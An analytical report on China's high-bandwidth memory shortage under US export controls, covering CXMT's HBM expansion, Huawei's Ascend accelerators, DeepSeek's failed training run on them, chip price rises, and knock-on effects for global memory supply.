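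SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. At a yield of 25%, 30,000 wafers produce only as much usable memory as about 11,000 would at SK Hynix's 70%. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it could nearly triple its output from the same number of wafers. American controls make it harder to raise yields by restricting some of the best tools, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines for bonding and cutting dies. They can also buy TSV etching tools from Tokyo Electron.

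Memory should explain less of Huawei's disadvantage as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

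### What the shortage means for developers

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blame Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model.

More HBM would probably not have saved that run. DeepSeek had the accelerators, and Epoch AI mainly blames Huawei's CANN software, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The episode shows that Chinese accelerators were a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training, however many a developer had. Epoch AI says Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia when they can.

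Huawei is much more competitive in inference than in training. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese developer therefore loses less by serving customers on Ascends than by training on them. If it has enough Ascends to do so, it can keep its Nvidia GPUs for training.

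The shortage has made Chinese AI chips more expensive. Reuters found that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their prices by 20% to 50%. According to TrendForce, Huawei's 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. A developer with 600 million yuan could have bought about 10,000 of them in January but fewer than 7,500 after the increase. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) notes that Cambricon's sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Higher prices therefore did not fully make up for the missing parts.

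Alibaba buys chips and also competes with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu and others make more accelerators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, favours Cambricon's chips, according to Patel and colleagues.

Huawei still produces enough accelerators for a large training run. A tenth of its 2026 production, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation, about two fifths of the compute used to train Grok 4. But half of the accelerators are 950PRs, which are better suited to work other than training, and many customers share the rest. As in the United States, a shortage of compute will probably limit experiments and service to users before it limits the final training run.

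Some developers have avoided the problem by renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in January 2025 that Chinese companies were seeking access to advanced chips in data centres around the world. Renting 20,000 B300s gives a developer about as much compute as 50,000 H100s or 100,000 Ascend 950s. The American limit on remote access, which began in November 2026, will make renting harder just as Huawei's stockpile of HBM runs out.

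### Do the controls help Chinese suppliers?

Patel and colleagues think the controls have worked. They argue that with unrestricted access to HBM, Huawei would have made millions more accelerators and DeepSeek would already have released R2 and V4 by September 2025. The stockpile and SMIC's capacity are good evidence for the first claim. The second is much weaker, because DeepSeek would still have had trouble with Huawei's software. The analysts also urge the government to tighten the controls, so they have an interest in arguing that the controls work.

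Others think the controls help Chinese suppliers. CXMT's HBM3E costs more than foreign HBM3E and performs worse, and most of what CXMT makes has to be scrapped. CXMT would struggle to sell it if Huawei and Alibaba could buy from SK Hynix. The HBM rule guarantees CXMT customers while it learns, and smuggled HBM sells for several times the normal price, so buyers find even CXMT's expensive memory attractive.

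Huawei has responded similarly. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, its toolmaking company, raised $2.8 billion. Epoch AI expects developers who have to use Ascend chips to find faults in CANN and help Huawei fix them, though this has only just begun.

Some of this would have happened without the controls, because China had wanted its own chip industry for decades. CXMT was founded in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM*, and started developing HBM3E as early as 2024, although the HBM rule only appeared that December. A Chinese state fund that started in May 2024 has put $2 billion into the company. The rule probably affected demand for CXMT's HBM more than the decision to develop it.

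The two effects also occur at different times. Chinese developers lose accelerators in 2026 and 2027, while most of the benefit to CXMT would come later, if at all. Epoch AI calculates that, even on an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By these estimates, the controls deprive China of far more computing power this decade than they help it gain. The balance could change over a longer period, especially if Huawei's plan to stack logic dies succeeds after 2030.

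### Effects on memory buyers elsewhere

The HBM rule leaves more memory for everyone else. If Huawei had been able to make five million 910Cs in 2026, it would have needed 640 million gigabytes of HBM, about 15% of worldwide demand and enough to equip 2.2 million Rubins. The real gain is smaller, because the 910C uses an older type of HBM and memory makers cannot convert all of their lines. The stockpile probably took little memory from other buyers in late 2024, since Samsung was selling HBM that Western accelerator designers had not wanted.

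The foundry rule did less for American developers. Huawei's dies came from TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so stopping the orders freed no N3 wafers.

Tool controls could reduce the world's memory supply, because Samsung and SK Hynix make some of their DRAM and flash memory in China. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) explains that on 31 December 2025 both companies' Chinese fabs, and a Dalian fab under Intel's name, lost their standing permission to receive American tools. American suppliers have needed export licences since then, which can delay deliveries and upgrades.

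A delay at a DRAM fab in China could affect AI developers even if the fab makes no HBM. Suppose SK Hynix lost 10,000 wafers a month of ordinary DRAM there and replaced them with South Korean wafers that would otherwise have become HBM. At roughly 1,000 gigabytes of HBM per wafer, accelerator designers would lose enough memory for about 35,000 Rubin GPUs a month. SK Hynix could instead let ordinary DRAM run short, which would raise prices for phone and server makers.

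CXMT could ease that shortage. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of world DRAM production. Its share of DRAM revenue was only 10% in the second quarter, so it probably earns less per wafer than its rivals. When phone and PC makers buy from CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix can use more of their own wafers for HBM. Huawei's use of ordinary DRAM in the 950PR offsets very little of this gain, since 750,000 of the chips need only about 0.2% of world supply.

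CXMT could also add to a glut by 2030. Patel and colleagues forecast 490,000 wafers a month, while analysts cited by Epoch AI expect its capacity to triple. The increase would equal 13% to 29% of current world production, at most about one year's growth for the industry, so CXMT could hardly cause prices to collapse by itself. Moving 100,000 wafers a month to HBM would also leave it fewer for ordinary DRAM. But CXMT has state support and may keep building after prices fall.
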